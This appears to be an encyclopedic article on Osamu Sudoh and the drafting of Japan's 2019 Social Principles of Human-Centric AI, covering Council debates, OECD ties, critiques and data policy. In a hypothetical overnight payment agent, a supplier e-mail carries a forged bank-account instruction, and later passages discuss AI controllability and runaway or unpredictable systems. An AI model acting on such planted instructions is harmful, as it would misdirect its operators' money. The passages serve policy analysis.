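# Osamu Sudoh and Japan's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI

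## Osamu Sudoh and the making of the principles

The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI are seven non-binding principles that the Japanese government adopted on 29 March 2019 for a society that relies heavily on artificial intelligence. They cover subjects such as privacy, education and fair competition. Osamu Sudoh (須藤修), then a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the 25-member Cabinet Office body (the Council) that drafted them.

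Sudoh trained as an economist and spent most of his career in social informatics, the study of how information technology and society shape each other. He moved to Chuo University in 2020. From 2016 he chaired the Conference toward AI Network Society, an expert body of Japan's communications ministry. He also sat on the expert group that prepared the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, and took part in UNESCO's work on AI. He later joined the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum founded in 2020.

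Sudoh's background shows in how he argued. In 内閣府's *第８回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), the Cabinet Office's minutes of the Council's eighth session, members struggled with the word "accountability". Sudoh told them that it comes from accounting, not law. He said it began with the ledger in which a lord kept track of his land and tenants, and that democracy reversed the relation, so the people now ask the powerful to show their books. For AI, he thought it would be enough to show the equivalent of the books, without much specialist data.

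The Social Principles are written for Society 5.0, the government's name for a future society that uses AI, connected devices and robots to solve social problems. It is numbered fifth because it follows the hunting, farming, industrial and information societies. One member, the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka, warned that few people abroad would recognise the term. The principles are soft law, meaning that they aim to guide conduct but carry no legal penalty of their own, unlike hard law, which is binding legislation that courts or regulators can enforce.

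### From the G7 to the Council

Japan had been promoting shared AI principles for two years before the Council met. According to 内閣府's *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), the minutes of the first session, the communications minister presented eight items to the other G7 information ministers at Takamatsu in 2016, as a first sketch of principles for AI developers. The ministry set up Sudoh's Conference that October. In July 2017 the Conference published draft guidelines for developers, explicitly "for international discussion", with nine principles:

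- collaboration
- transparency
- controllability
- safety
- security
- privacy
- ethics
- user assistance
- accountability

The ministry sorted these by whether they were meant to increase the benefits of AI, curb its risks, or make the public readier to accept it. It described the guidelines as non-binding soft law for countries to share and already gave a "human-centred society" as their aim. In September 2017 the G7 ministers adopted human-centric AI as a common vision, and the Council took its name from that vision.

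The 2017 draft was written only for developers. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence had published ethical guidelines for researchers, and Keidanren, the main business federation, was working on principles for companies. The Council's job was to draw on all of this work to write principles for society as a whole, which Japan could then take to the G7 and the OECD.

### The members and the chair

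The Council first met on 8 May 2018 and held eight sessions that year, the last on 13 December. It sat under the government's AI technology strategy council, whose chair, Yuichiro Anzai, appointed Sudoh. Sudoh named the vice-chair, Hiroaki Kitano, who ran Sony's computer science laboratory and led Keidanren's work on AI principles. The rules made the sessions public but allowed the chair to close one if he saw a need. Sudoh had more influence through the practical work of running the agenda, discussing with Kitano and the secretariat who should write which part, and editing the drafts.

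According to the affiliations in the attendance lists, eleven of the 25 members came from companies, among them Sony, Yahoo Japan, Toyota, Hitachi, NEC, NTT Data and the start-up Preferred Networks. Six worked at universities, including Sudoh and two law professors, and four at public research institutes. The remaining four were Fukuoka; a director of the Japan Medical Association; the head of the Japan Deep Learning Association; and Noriko Kondo, who ran a volunteer group on technology for older and disabled people. No member came from a trade union or a consumer organisation. In 内閣府's *第６回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), the AI researcher Koichi Hori reports back from a UNESCO round table where women made up about half the speakers and half the audience, and remarks that the Council had too many men.

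Because so many members came from business, the first session was largely about Japan losing to the United States and China. Kitano compared Japan's position to being five goals down in an away match, and Yutaka Matsuo of the Deep Learning Association said that principles meant nothing unless Japan won in industry. Hori disagreed, saying that the Council had little need to discuss Japanese wins and losses if the text was for the world. Takehiro Ohya, a legal philosopher at Keio University, made a similar point on practical grounds. He said that no other country would adopt principles that Japan had proposed to suit its own firms, so the text had to work both as fine words abroad and as policy at home. Sudoh mostly let the members argue, but he asked for a simple, coherent concept and for principles that the large American companies would respond to.

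### How the draft changed

In *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision*, Maruyama (2023) used quantitative text analysis of the minutes from the eight 2018 sessions to track how the topics changed from one session to the next. (This is M. Maruyama, not the Council member Hiroshi Maruyama.) The analysis cannot show who changed a given sentence, and it does not cover the last revisions of early 2019. Tracing those revisions requires comparing the drafts.

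The largest change came between 2 October and 6 November. The October outline was based on five values: diversity, productivity, creativity, sustainability and safety. 内閣府's *第７回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), the minutes of the November session, records three values instead: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Both outlines had seven principles, but the two lists differed.

| Subject | October outline | November outline |
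| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-centric AI | A principle | A principle |
| Education | A principle | A principle |
| Privacy and security | One joint principle | Two principles |
| Diversity and inclusion | A principle | One of the three values |
| Free flow of data, care about bias | A principle | Spread over other principles |
| Restraint on state interference | A principle | No principle of its own |
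| Clear rights over data, liability and intellectual property | A principle | No principle of its own |
| Fair competition | No principle of its own | A principle |
| Fairness, accountability, transparency | Open question | A principle |
| Innovation | No principle of its own | A principle |

The November list survived into the final text. Sudoh credited the secretariat with the restructuring, and the split between principles for society and principles for developers followed a proposal by Kitano. Sudoh decided where the effort should go. Susumu Hirano, one of the law professors, pointed out that Sudoh's other body, the Conference, had already spent a year or two on rules for developers and users. Sudoh agreed to keep the part on developers and users short and concentrate on the social principles, which were new. He also advised against a line about Japan leading the world in building an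 AI-Ready Society, a society whose people, firms, institutions and data have been adapted to AI. He said he had just come back from Estonia and that the Estonians would call the claim untrue.

That same morning the Nikkei newspaper had reported on a European proposal for AI ethics rules. Sudoh found its wording rather strong. He personally thought the Council should avoid obstructing research and use, while making sure society could still exercise control.

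Three weeks later the Nikkei ran a front-page story about the Council, reporting that Japan would demand accountability from companies and pass legislation. Sudoh opened the December session by correcting it. He said that neither the government, nor he, nor Kitano had any such plan, and that the Council, like the OECD, wanted best practice and a non-binding text. Fukuoka concluded from the episode that people would read statements of ideals as duties on companies, so the wording on privacy and accountability needed particular care.

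The Cabinet Office minutes of that session show that Sudoh edited the text himself. He had received additions to the innovation principle at three in the morning and replied by six saying which ones he would accept. He had cut English loanwords because Japanese people would be reading the text, and had written the closing section with the secretariat. When Hiroshi Maruyama noticed that a passage on "agile" governance was missing, Sudoh said it had to go back in.

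The drafters had written that AI must not infringe the basic human rights guaranteed by "the constitution", and Sudoh had added "of Japan" to make clear which one. Kitano thought this would be too narrow if ideas of human rights broadened. Ohya suggested "the constitution and international norms", which readers in each country could apply to their own constitution. Fukuoka preferred not to mention a constitution, since a bad one might permit abuses. Sudoh, who said he had also had doubts about the phrase, postponed the decision for further consultation. The final text uses Ohya's wording.

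The wording on accountability changed more. The December draft called for an appropriate explanation of how an AI system operates. Ohya objected that this sounded like a duty to explain the system's inner workings, and Hiroshi Nakagawa of the research institute RIKEN doubted that anyone could explain them intelligibly. By February the draft called instead for something weaker that developers can meet: an explanation of how the data were obtained and used, and of what had been done to make sure the results were appropriate.

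### Public comment and the last session

The government published the draft at the end of December and took comments from 15 January to 14 February 2019. According to 内閣府's *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議議事録* (2019), the government received 115 comments, 92 from ten organisations and 23 from eight individuals. The organisations the secretariat named in the discussion were all technology companies or their associations, including Intel, IBM Japan, Fujitsu, Salesforce and JEITA, the Japanese electronics industry association.

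Before the members met again on 28 February, the government re-established the Council under a committee of ministers chaired by the chief cabinet secretary, so that the principles could become the whole government's position. Sudoh had announced the change in December. He was absent from the February session, and Kitano presided.

The members went through the secretariat's revisions line by line and reversed many of them. They kept a small correction to the introduction, which no longer implied that the text dealt with all 17 of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They restored a blunt warning that AI systems cannot always respond properly to rare events or deliberate attacks, after the statistician Tomoyuki Higuchi said the revision had weakened its message. They also rejected a statement, based on a comment from JEITA, that systems should let a person intervene. Kitano argued that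 where a machine reliably does better, human intervention could make the outcome worse and even lead to deaths.

Several points remained open. Commenters had called the definition of AI too broad, and the members disagreed about it. The members also worried that a new phrase on data crossing borders might conflict with Japan's privacy law, and that a promise of open government data went further than policy did. Kitano proposed that they settle these points over e-mail by about 7 March and leave the final text to the chair and vice-chair. Sudoh therefore shared the final say even though he missed the last meeting. The minutes don't show which of the late changes were his.

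### The OECD and G20 principles

The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, about two months after Japan adopted its own. The G20 followed in June, under Japan's presidency, with principles drawn from the OECD's. Given the timetable of the drafting, the relationship between the texts was more complicated than Japan's coming first and the others building on it.

The OECD's expert group began work in September 2018 and held its fourth and last planned session in February 2019, before the Council had settled the wording of Japan's principles. Japan's final text therefore came too late to shape the experts' draft. Its December draft could have influenced the experts, as could Sudoh and Hirano, the two Council members in the group. The secretariat said in February that both had been presenting Japan's principles to the group, and that Sudoh had also described them on a panel at MIT in January.

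Sudoh gave the Council his own account in December, after a session in Paris that had lasted eight or nine hours. The experts were already discussing human-centred values, well-being, fairness, transparency and accountability, along with a separate set of principles for policymakers. He said that an expert from MIT had called the Council's work "excellent" and that the American side had gone from reluctance to active cooperation. He did not claim that Japan had caused this change, and neither he nor Hirano named in their reports a clause that the OECD had taken from Japan. Both men were also participants reporting to their own side, and had some reason to be upbeat.

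Work abroad also influenced the Japanese draft. In the same report, Sudoh said that the draft needed more on governance and more encouragement for industry, and that the OECD was already covering both. The secretariat compared the Council's text with the European Union's draft guidelines, which were on almost the same schedule. It found the two broadly alike, except that the European draft had no principles on fair competition or innovation. The secretariat thought Japan could present those principles as its own.

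I think Japan helped start the discussion in 2016 and played a real part in it afterwards, but the overlap between the texts is weak evidence of who copied whom.

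## What "human-centric" means, and what it leaves undecided

The Social Principles begin with three values, go on to describe the AI-Ready Society that would put them into practice, and then set out the seven principles. In the English version from the Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI, the values are:

- dignity: people should use AI as a tool to extend their abilities, without becoming overly dependent on it or using it to control others for the sake of efficiency
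- diversity and inclusion: people with different backgrounds and values should be able to pursue their own well-being
- sustainability: AI should help to create new businesses, reduce social disparities and deal with problems such as climate change

The Council addressed the seven principles to society as a whole, and especially to legislatures and government bodies:

1. Human-centric
2. Education and literacy
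3. Privacy protection
4. Security
5. Fair competition
6. Fairness, accountability and transparency
7. Innovation

The Council wrote only two paragraphs for developers and companies, in which it asks them to adopt their own principles based on the Social Principles. It uses "human-centric" in the names of both the whole document and its first principle, which is much narrower.

### The principles on people, security and fairness

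The human-centric principle begins with its firmest requirement, that the use of AI must not infringe the basic rights guaranteed by the constitution and international standards. Those rights exist whether or not anyone adopts the Social Principles. The principle's other provisions are looser. AI should expand people's abilities, partly by taking over some of their work. The Council called it "desirable" to have education and other safeguards so that people don't become over-dependent on AI or use it to manipulate other people's decisions. Developers, suppliers and users should answer for the consequences, depending on the nature of the problem, and should make systems easy enough to use that people with little access to information or technology don't fall behind.

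Under the central clause, people must judge and decide for themselves how to use AI. This covers which tasks they hand over and on what terms, but doesn't require a person to check each result. The members knew that deciding how to use AI differs from checking its results, since at their last session they rejected a sentence about letting a person intervene.

The security principle concerns safety as much as hacking. The Council expected automation to make society much safer overall, but it also warned of rare events and deliberate attacks, a warning the members had restored at their last session. Society should therefore weigh the benefits against the risks, support research into assessing and reducing those risks, and manage them, including through cybersecurity. It must also avoid depending on one or a few types of AI, presumably because a single fault could then affect everyone at once.

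Under the principle of fairness, accountability and transparency, AI must not lead to unjustified discrimination on grounds such as race, gender, nationality, age, political beliefs or religion. People should get an explanation suited to the case, including when AI is in use as well as the February draft's points about data and results. They should also have chances to discuss the use of AI openly, and society needs a mechanism to ensure that AI, its data and its algorithms deserve trust.

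### Why the text does not define AI

The Council gave two reasons for leaving AI undefined. The first was that researchers don't agree on a definition. A European Commission expert group had defined AI as a system that performs intelligent operations, which leaves open what "intelligent" means. The Council found a well-known definition by the American computer scientist Nils Nilsson just as ambiguous, and thought the vagueness had even helped research. The second reason was that organisations usually use AI as part of a larger information system, so the Council applied its principles to "highly complex information systems in general".

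This addresses a loophole that Yutaka Matsuo of the Deep Learning Association pointed out at the first session. He said that as long as AI had no settled definition, anyone who wanted to evade rules about it could, and he asked whether Google, for example, is AI.

The Council did not make clear which systems the principles cover. It first limited them to complex systems that contain some AI technology. In the next sentence, it dropped that condition and treated AI as complex information systems in general, which could include an airline's old booking system.

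Yusuke Doi of Preferred Networks, who was standing in for Hiroshi Maruyama, had asked the Council to settle the meaning of "AI" first. He offered three meanings: general AI of the kind in the robot stories *Doraemon* and *Astro Boy*, automation through linked information systems, and statistical machine learning, which was his company's business. He wanted to keep the second separate from the third, and said that Facebook's possible influence on the American presidential election was a different problem from AI. The Council's wording covers both the second and third meanings without distinguishing them.

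### The argument over the name

Two members objected to the Council's name near the end of the first session, according to the Cabinet Office minutes. Koichi Hori said that people would normally take "AI society" to mean a society of AIs, and suggested "AI-using society" or "AI-embedded society". Sudoh said he understood the point, but the ministries had already set up the Council under that name, and perhaps a subtitle could explain the nuance.

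Kazuto Ataka, chief strategy officer of Yahoo Japan, then said that "human-centric" made no sense to him. He argued that the phrase should be dropped because "artificial" already means made by people, which puts people at the centre by definition. Sudoh answered that this was true of AI as a tool, but that "human" here meant flesh-and-blood people. He added that Europeans and Americans often say "human-centric", so the phrase would sound natural to them and odd only in Japanese. Hiroshi Nakagawa agreed that Westerners have a strong sense of AI as a tool. Sudoh concluded that the name could stay.

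I think Sudoh's case was stronger than Ataka's, mainly because of the remark about living people. Ataka confuses who made a thing with whom it serves. People make weapons too, and Ataka himself wanted the principles to ban the use of AI in them. The appeal to Western usage is weaker, since it shows only that foreigners will recognise the phrase.

Calling AI a tool also raises the question of whose tool it is, because a tool serves its user, who may not be the person it affects. Junichi Tsujii, who became head of a national AI research centre in 2015, later described human-centred AI in Japio as judging technology from the side of the people it affects, which is a stronger demand than treating AI as a tool.

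Hori got a procedural answer, but had noticed a real ambiguity. The misreading would be harmless if AI were only a tool, because there could then be no society of AIs. Earlier in the same session, however, Nakagawa had described personal AI agents that would hold people's data and make contracts with one another, and Sudoh had said he fully agreed. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence went further in its 2017 guidelines. It expected AI itself to follow them in order to become a member or "quasi-member" of society, as James Wright points out in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023). The English title of the principles happens to avoid the ambiguity because "social" describes the principles, but the Japanese title still contains the words for "AI society".

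### A bank's lending model

Suppose a bank scores new loan applicants with a model trained on its past loans, and accepts or refuses them based on the scores. Under the human-centric principle, the bank has to respect the applicants' rights and its managers have to decide how to use the model. They could make that decision once, by setting a minimum score. The principle doesn't settle whether a loan officer must look at each refusal, or whether an applicant can insist on a human decision. It also doesn't settle how the bank should divide responsibility with a vendor that built the model and a credit bureau that supplied the data.

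The security principle gives the bank a reason to test the model against events that were rare in its data, such as a sudden recession, and against applicants who have learned which false answers raise a score. It doesn't say how much testing is enough. The warning about relying on a few types of AI also applies, because if most banks buy the same model, an applicant it wrongly marks down may find no bank willing to lend. No single bank can fix that, and the Council addressed the warning to "society" without saying who should act on it.

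Fairness is harder still, because people can defend either equal approval rates or accurate decisions as fair, and the ban on "unjustified" discrimination doesn't settle which is required. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to a bank for loans, and 900 of the women and 800 of the men would repay. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 90% of the women and 80% of the men. To make the rates equal, the bank could turn down 100 women who would repay or lend to 100 men who wouldn't.

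Past loan decisions may reflect prejudice. Yasuo Kuniyoshi, a robotics researcher at the University of Tokyo, told the first session that a model trained on biased data will reproduce the bias. To correct it, developers would have to teach the model something that isn't in the data, and he said no technique for this existed yet.

In Science Portal's *The AI Act [Part 2] Addressing the Challenge of AI Uncontrollability* (2026), Susumu Hirano, the law professor who sat on the Council, raises a related problem about hiring. Companies rarely learn how the applicants they rejected would have done, so they can't properly check the predictions. A bank has the same problem, because it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid.

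The bank should also tell applicants that it used AI, where the data came from and how it checked the results. An applicant could learn all of this and still not know why the bank refused her loan. The Council's list is open-ended, so someone could argue that the bank should also give its reasons, but the list doesn't explicitly require them.

Hirano describes an American case in which Houston's school district dismissed teachers whom a vendor's algorithm had rated lowest. The vendor withheld its code as a trade secret, even from the district, so the district couldn't explain the ratings. The teachers and their union sued, and by Hirano's account the court concluded that the district could not use a system that could not be adequately explained. This rule, which came from constitutional law, is much clearer than anything in the Social Principles.

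### An AI agent working overnight

Unlike a lending model, which only produces a score, an AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal and can carry on for hours. The Japanese government now promotes such systems. In slides from July 2026, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) presented agents and AI-driven machines as a way to ease the labour shortage. The slides also include an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could cut working time by 17.2% on average, equivalent to about 12 million workers.

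Suppose a company tells an AI agent in the evening to clear a backlog of supplier payments, and nobody checks its work until morning. The view of AI as a tool fits part of this case well. A person chose the goal, as the Council wrote that people must still do when they entrust complex processes to machines. People also leave many other machines running unattended. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the company can't excuse itself by blaming the agent, just as it couldn't by blaming a spreadsheet.

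Viewing AI as a tool helps less with the question of control. Overnight, the agent may make hundreds of choices that nobody at the company foresaw. A supplier's e-mail might contain a forged instruction to change a bank account, the kind of deliberate attack the Council warned about, with nobody there to notice. The company decided how to use the agent at six in the evening, but it's hard to say that it decided what the agent did overnight. None of the seven principles specifically requires a spending limit, an activity log, a way to stop the agent or a person on call.

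In *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生*, an article in the communications ministry's journal, Satoshi Kurihara of Keio University treats tool-type AI and autonomous AI as separate categories. The Social Principles do not make this distinction, so the same clause covers an agent that runs overnight and a translation program.

The gap is odd because control had already been raised. The 2017 draft guidelines for developers had a principle of controllability, and a Cabinet Office advisory board had listed, among its research issues, how to keep AI technology from becoming uncontrollable. The most likely explanation is that control looked like a matter for developers and users, and the Council left most such matters to the Conference, Sudoh's other body. According to Wright, the Conference's 2019 guidelines on using AI do mention human intervention where appropriate. But the Council was writing above all for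 lawmakers, and whether to allow systems that their owners can't stop is surely a question for lawmakers.

### Runaway AI, misuse and what Sudoh said later

The first session included little discussion of AI escaping human control. Ataka said the principles should aim more at preventing misuse, by which he meant distorted data and weapons, than at preventing runaway AI. (A minute later he summed up his first point as preventing runaway AI, which was probably a slip.) Doi thought a debate about general AI could not be precise, because any real threat would probably differ from the one people imagined.

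Nakagawa saw the danger in several AIs interacting. He gave the example of trading programs that cause sudden market crashes nobody properly understands, and suggested using other AIs to watch from outside and give warnings. Kuniyoshi said controllability appeared in the existing guidelines as if it were simple, but current technology could not deliver it. Ryota Kanai, founder of the start-up Araya, believed that AI might one day be conscious. He wanted researchers to study scenarios for the "singularity", the point at which AI overtakes people, so that it would no longer be a matter of belief.

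Nakagawa's and Kuniyoshi's remarks are the most relevant now, since both apply directly to today's AI agents. Sudoh thanked the speakers but didn't discuss the subject himself.

The Conference had the same disagreement. One of its drafters told Wright that the computer scientists argued people would not be able to control AI in future, while the legal scholars said they must. The drafters looked for abstract, non-binding wording that both sides could accept. "Controllability" in the 2017 draft may therefore have been an aim more than a shared belief that people could control AI.

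The subject came up again in June 2023, at a joint session that Sudoh chaired. The ministry's summary, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第24回）ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第20回）合同会議 議事概要* (総務省, 2023), records a challenge from Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher who had also been on the Council. He said that the focus on generative AI was too narrow, because programs such as Auto-GPT were already adding autonomy to language models. He asked how countries should respond if someone outside their jurisdiction built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. He also thought that human-centrism was a Western emphasis and that Japan should advocate coexistence with AI. An official replied that the ministry first wanted to publish what it could that year. Sudoh's recorded remarks don't address either point, and he closed by telling members that time was very short.

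By March 2025, Sudoh had named three issues in advanced AI that he thought needed study: how far language models understand what they write, how to bring AI's moral reasoning into line with people's, and the need for sustained work on several scenarios for AGI. He listed them in *先進的生成AIシステムとAI人材育成* (須藤, 2025), his slides for a talk on generative AI and training.

The slides also describe Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", a language model that drafts statements for a divided group to agree on. In an experiment with 439 British participants, 56% preferred its drafts and 44% preferred a human mediator's. Sudoh concluded that AI can mediate a debate but for now can't chair one, since a chair has to persuade people. Mediation already goes beyond his 2018 description of AI as a tool. He then asked whether people should keep AI from chairing debates in future as well, and said that universities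 should work on such questions.

Sudoh has kept up with the subject since. 中央大学AI・データサイエンスセンター's *先進生成AIの動向とAIガバナンス* (2025) advertised a lecture he was to give that July, whose topics included agents, and the OECD's profile page, *Osamu Sudoh*, lists him in its expert groups on AI futures and on AI risk and accountability. He seems to have made no public statement on whether the Social Principles should have included controllability, or on what people should do about a system they can't stop.

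Hirano is more direct in the 2026 interview, where he treats uncontrollability and opacity as inherent problems of AI. He gives the example of an armed robot whose behavior nobody can predict. It may attack civilians or its own side, and engineers may not know what to fix if they can't see how it reached its decision. Hirano is content to let AI sort cucumbers or call tennis balls in or out, but is wary of using it for value judgments that affect people's lives or rights. He takes the human-centric idea to mean that AI should not harm people and that nobody should use AI that can't be trusted.

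That reading is stricter than the text and doesn't fully settle the case of the payment agent, whose individual steps are mostly mechanical. For more powerful systems, Hirano suggests in Science Portal's *The AI Act [Part 1] Recognizing the risks of entrusting our lives* (2026) that the government could use its investigative power under the AI Promotion Act, Japan's 2025 AI law, to follow the research and prepare for AI that surpasses and threatens people.

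### The charge of ethics-washing

The most substantial scholarly criticism comes from Wright, who studied the official documents and interviewed three members of the committees that wrote Japan's AI principles. He calls the result ethics-washing on a national scale, meaning that good principles hide a lack of change. In his view, the Social Principles put technology first, and society is expected to adapt. He also argues that the government's futuristic visions draw attention away from present harms such as sex discrimination. As evidence, he notes that women made up only 13.8% of the Council, which wrote a text about overcoming barriers of gender.

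The point about the members is hard to answer. The point about futuristic visions applies more to Society 5.0 than to the seven principles, which deal with biased data, discrimination and the failings of current AI, and contain very little about advanced systems.

The best reply to concerns about society adapting to AI is that adaptation can protect people, as pedestrian crossings did when streets were adapted to cars. The Council wanted people to learn to recognise bias in data, and it wanted social systems to deal with the inequality and exclusion that AI might cause. It also made human rights a limit on every use of AI.

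Wright's interviewees offer a different defence, saying that vague wording was needed to reach agreement. One Council member described trying to keep the text acceptable to both the United States and China. The members had discussed a principle against military AI, in the spirit of the article of Japan's constitution that renounces war, but dropped it so that other countries could agree. This is a fair account of how international texts come about, but it also supports part of Wright's case, because the Council gave up one of the few proposals that would have ruled out a whole class of uses. The human-centric principle lets people decide how to use AI but has no clause on whether to use it at all.

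## Data and the AI-Ready Society

The Council assumed that Japan would use AI widely, and asked what would have to change first. Its answer was the AI-Ready Society, which it defined in a footnote as a society that already benefits from AI or could introduce it as soon as needed. In such a society, people would know enough to use AI at work and at home, companies would build their strategies around it, and "all information" would exist in a digital form that AI can analyse.

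The phrase "AI-ready" came from business. Kitano used it to describe Keidanren's work, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府) minutes of the first session. He argued that new technology achieves little unless organisations and society restructure, and he wanted an "AI-Ready Japan". Ataka proposed an AI-ready planet. The conclusion of the published text still refers to Japan leading the world in AI-readiness, despite Sudoh's advice.

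The Council asked for five changes and called them equally important:

- **Human potential:** People should understand what AI does well and badly, and recognise that bias in data can come from statistics, social conditions or malice. Enough people in every field should be able to design AI systems.
- **Social systems:** Health care, finance, insurance, transport and energy should adapt as AI develops, and should share infrastructure that lets their data connect.
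- **Industrial structures:** Work should be flexible and internationally open, companies should compete fairly, and start-ups should attract more investment.
- **Innovation systems:** Universities, companies and the public should all take part in research, with data of every kind available instantly and securely.
- **Governance:** Government, industry, researchers and the public should keep revising the other four, and should listen to people who have trouble making themselves heard.

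The changes to social systems and innovation both depend on data that many organisations can use. The Council did not set a deadline for such data or make any ministry responsible for producing it.

### Education, competition, innovation and privacy

Four of the seven principles support these changes most directly. Under the education principle, what people need to know about AI depends on their role. Policymakers and managers need an accurate understanding of AI, including its deliberate misuse. Users need a general idea of how it works, and developers need some social science and ethics as well as the technology. The Council wanted everyone, from early childhood to old age, to be able to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science. It also wanted companies and citizens to share this work with schools.

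Sudoh singled out this principle in *人工知能がもたらす社会的インパクトと人間の共進化* (2018), an article on how people and AI might evolve together. He proposed a three-part course of advanced study. Students would begin with logic and the different ways in which disciplines understand the world, then study statistics, mathematical modelling and a range of AI algorithms, and finally carry out real projects on powerful computers. He thought the mathematical part would determine whether people could control AI as a tool. The course, which he presented as his personal proposal, goes far beyond the basic literacy in the principle.

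Under the competition principle, if one country or a few companies hold most of the resources for AI, they must not use that position to collect data unfairly, and a dominant country must not infringe the sovereignty of others. AI should also not unfairly concentrate wealth and influence among a few. Ryota Kanai had raised this worry at the first session, saying that ordinary people probably fear that a few very powerful organisations will use AI to win everything.

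The Council intended the innovation principle to help data and people move more freely. It called for equal partnerships between universities and companies, shared computing resources, better ways to test the quality of AI, and deregulation where rules get in the way. It also said that data from every field should be usable across borders "without being monopolized". But a large platform that collects its data fairly and then refuses to share them does not clearly breach the competition principle, and the innovation principle makes no particular body responsible for making it share.

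The privacy principle addresses AI's ability to estimate a person's politics, finances and tastes with great accuracy from records of their behaviour. The Council thought this might call for more care than the ordinary handling of personal data. No use of AI, including by the government, should infringe a person's freedom, dignity or equality. Protection should match the data's sensitivity, with more for medical histories and criminal records than for facts that are already partly public. People should also be "substantially involved" in managing the privacy of their own data.

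### Sudoh's case for standardised data

Standardising data means agreeing on units, codes and definitions, and cleaning it means removing errors and duplicates. If one hospital records blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre and another in millimoles per litre, a reading of 100 at the first is about 5.6 at the second, and a model trained on the raw numbers from both would learn false patterns. Standardising and cleaning are tedious and expensive, and each organisation can reasonably hope that the others will adapt instead.

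Sudoh raised this at the first session, drawing on five or six years as chair of a committee on common data standards for the economy ministry and its IT agency. He complained that ministries and municipalities had not cooperated. He wanted to put machine learning to good use, but said that data nobody could standardise or clean would never become "big data". Companies' data were just as fragmented. Japan therefore lacked the conditions to become strong in AI, however much it wanted to.

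The chief data scientist of the insurer Sompo agreed with him about companies, saying that getting data out of old systems took so long that firms had to fix their basic IT before they could think about AI.

Sudoh had met the same obstacles in his own research. In *ビッグデータ・ＡＩ時代の社会情報学 その２* (2016), a University of Tokyo lecture, he named five:

- the organisations that hold data don't work together
- clearing copyright takes a great deal of effort
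- formats differ
- definitions differ
- any use has to respect the protection of personal information

He then described a project to forecast how a growth strategy would affect Tottori prefecture's economy in 2020. His team chose Tottori partly because they could be sure of getting the data. They started from an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other. The existing table didn't list new sectors such as next-generation devices separately, so the team surveyed them. Of all the tables consistent with the survey, they chose the one closest to the existing table, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. This method could reconcile the survey with the existing table, but it couldn't replace data that a ministry refused to release. The team forecast that 70 billion yen of direct activity would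 produce 105.4 billion yen in total.

That is why Sudoh wanted national authority behind shared platforms. As an example, he told the Council that the British health ministry, the US National Institutes of Health and Sweden's Karolinska Institute had standardised and shared their data on diseases, and that companies were desperate to get in. He gave no name or date for this arrangement, so it's hard to tell which data the three had shared or on what legal basis. The example also only partly fits his point, because Karolinska is a medical university and can't order hospitals to adopt its formats.

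In the same discussion, the director from the Japan Medical Association said that the association had proposed a standard format to insurers and health-check providers and had collected about a million records without state funding. A private body can therefore make some progress by agreement. But the association wanted data from the whole country, and hoped that the health ministry would start paying once the collection was large enough.

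### Data that people hold themselves

Just before Sudoh's remarks on medical data, Nakagawa had proposed personal AI agents, which are almost the opposite of a national platform. Each person would entrust an agent with all their data, from birth to death. Nakagawa argued that even Google and Amazon have only a lopsided selection of data about anyone, whereas the agent would have the most accurate record there is. Yasuo Kuniyoshi thought ownership was the essential point. People would decide who could use their data and would share in the benefits, and AI could help those who lacked the knowledge to decide.

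For example, a hospital researching diabetes might send a request to thousands of agents. Each agent would check the purpose, the safeguards and any payment against its owner's wishes, then release the records under a contract or refuse. Sudoh, who had backed Nakagawa's idea, said he hoped to expand a similar project at his university. Nakagawa added that RIKEN was preparing a trial with several hospitals.

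Sudoh backed both personal control and national platforms in a single reply. The two are partly compatible, because agents also need common formats for a hospital to understand the data they send. They conflict when people refuse to share their records. Suppose that 100 of a region's 10,000 patients have a stigmatized illness. If half of those 100 refuse, and a tenth of the other patients do, researchers get 8,960 records, 50 of them from people with the illness. The illness will then appear little more than half as common as it really is.

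The privacy principle doesn't settle this conflict, because being "substantially involved" could mean a right to refuse or only a page of settings. The Council reasoned that people who feel safe will provide data and benefit from doing so. This is plausible for most people, but it leaves out those who feel safe and still object. The Council also wanted the balance between using and protecting data to reflect a society's culture and common understanding, but the majority's understanding may be little help to a patient with an unusual reason for secrecy.

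In *これからのデジタルトランスフォーメーション政策と空間変容* (須藤, 2022), slides for a talk on digital policy, Sudoh pointed to secure computation, which lets organisations calculate a joint result without seeing one another's records. Hospitals could use it to count cases together while keeping patients' files private, but they would still need a rule on whether patients could opt out of the count.

### Networks and creativity in his earlier work

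Sudoh's older theory probably explains why he saw no contradiction. In the 2018 article he restated the argument of his 1995 book *複合的ネットワーク社会* ("compound network society"). He defined a network as a connection between independent participants who exchange ideas freely. In his account, a network always risks becoming a closed hierarchy as a few participants accumulate information and authority. His safeguard was for people to belong to several networks at once, so that they would depend on no single one and would bring in outside information that disturbs each network and helps it reorganise. On this view, connecting data is good as long as the people and organisations involved keep their independence.

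He also continued to divide human action into three types. Purposive action pursues a given goal efficiently, conformist action follows the norms of a group, and creative action connects information from different areas of life and changes how people connect it. He expected AI to take over much purposive action, including a large part of what people now call work. In 2018 he thought deep learning was poor at creativity but useful as a tool for creative people.

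Sudoh's more practical work includes papers on digital government, data sharing in home care and Japan's national identification number, according to the Tokyo Foundation's list of his publications. In 2018, he and a co-author described the number, a common identifier that only a state can issue to everyone, as a possible basis for Society 5.0.

Sudoh's theory has stayed much the same through a great deal of technical change. In 2018 he wrote that people could make creativity central to social life if they made the best use of AI and information networks. In *DXを高度化する生成・マルチモーダルAIと人間の社会的行為* (須藤, 2024), slides for a February 2024 talk, he repeated the sentence almost word for word but credited generative and multimodal AI instead. He may be right, but readers can learn little about any particular technology from a prediction that fits each new one equally well.

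### The Tokyo Foundation talks

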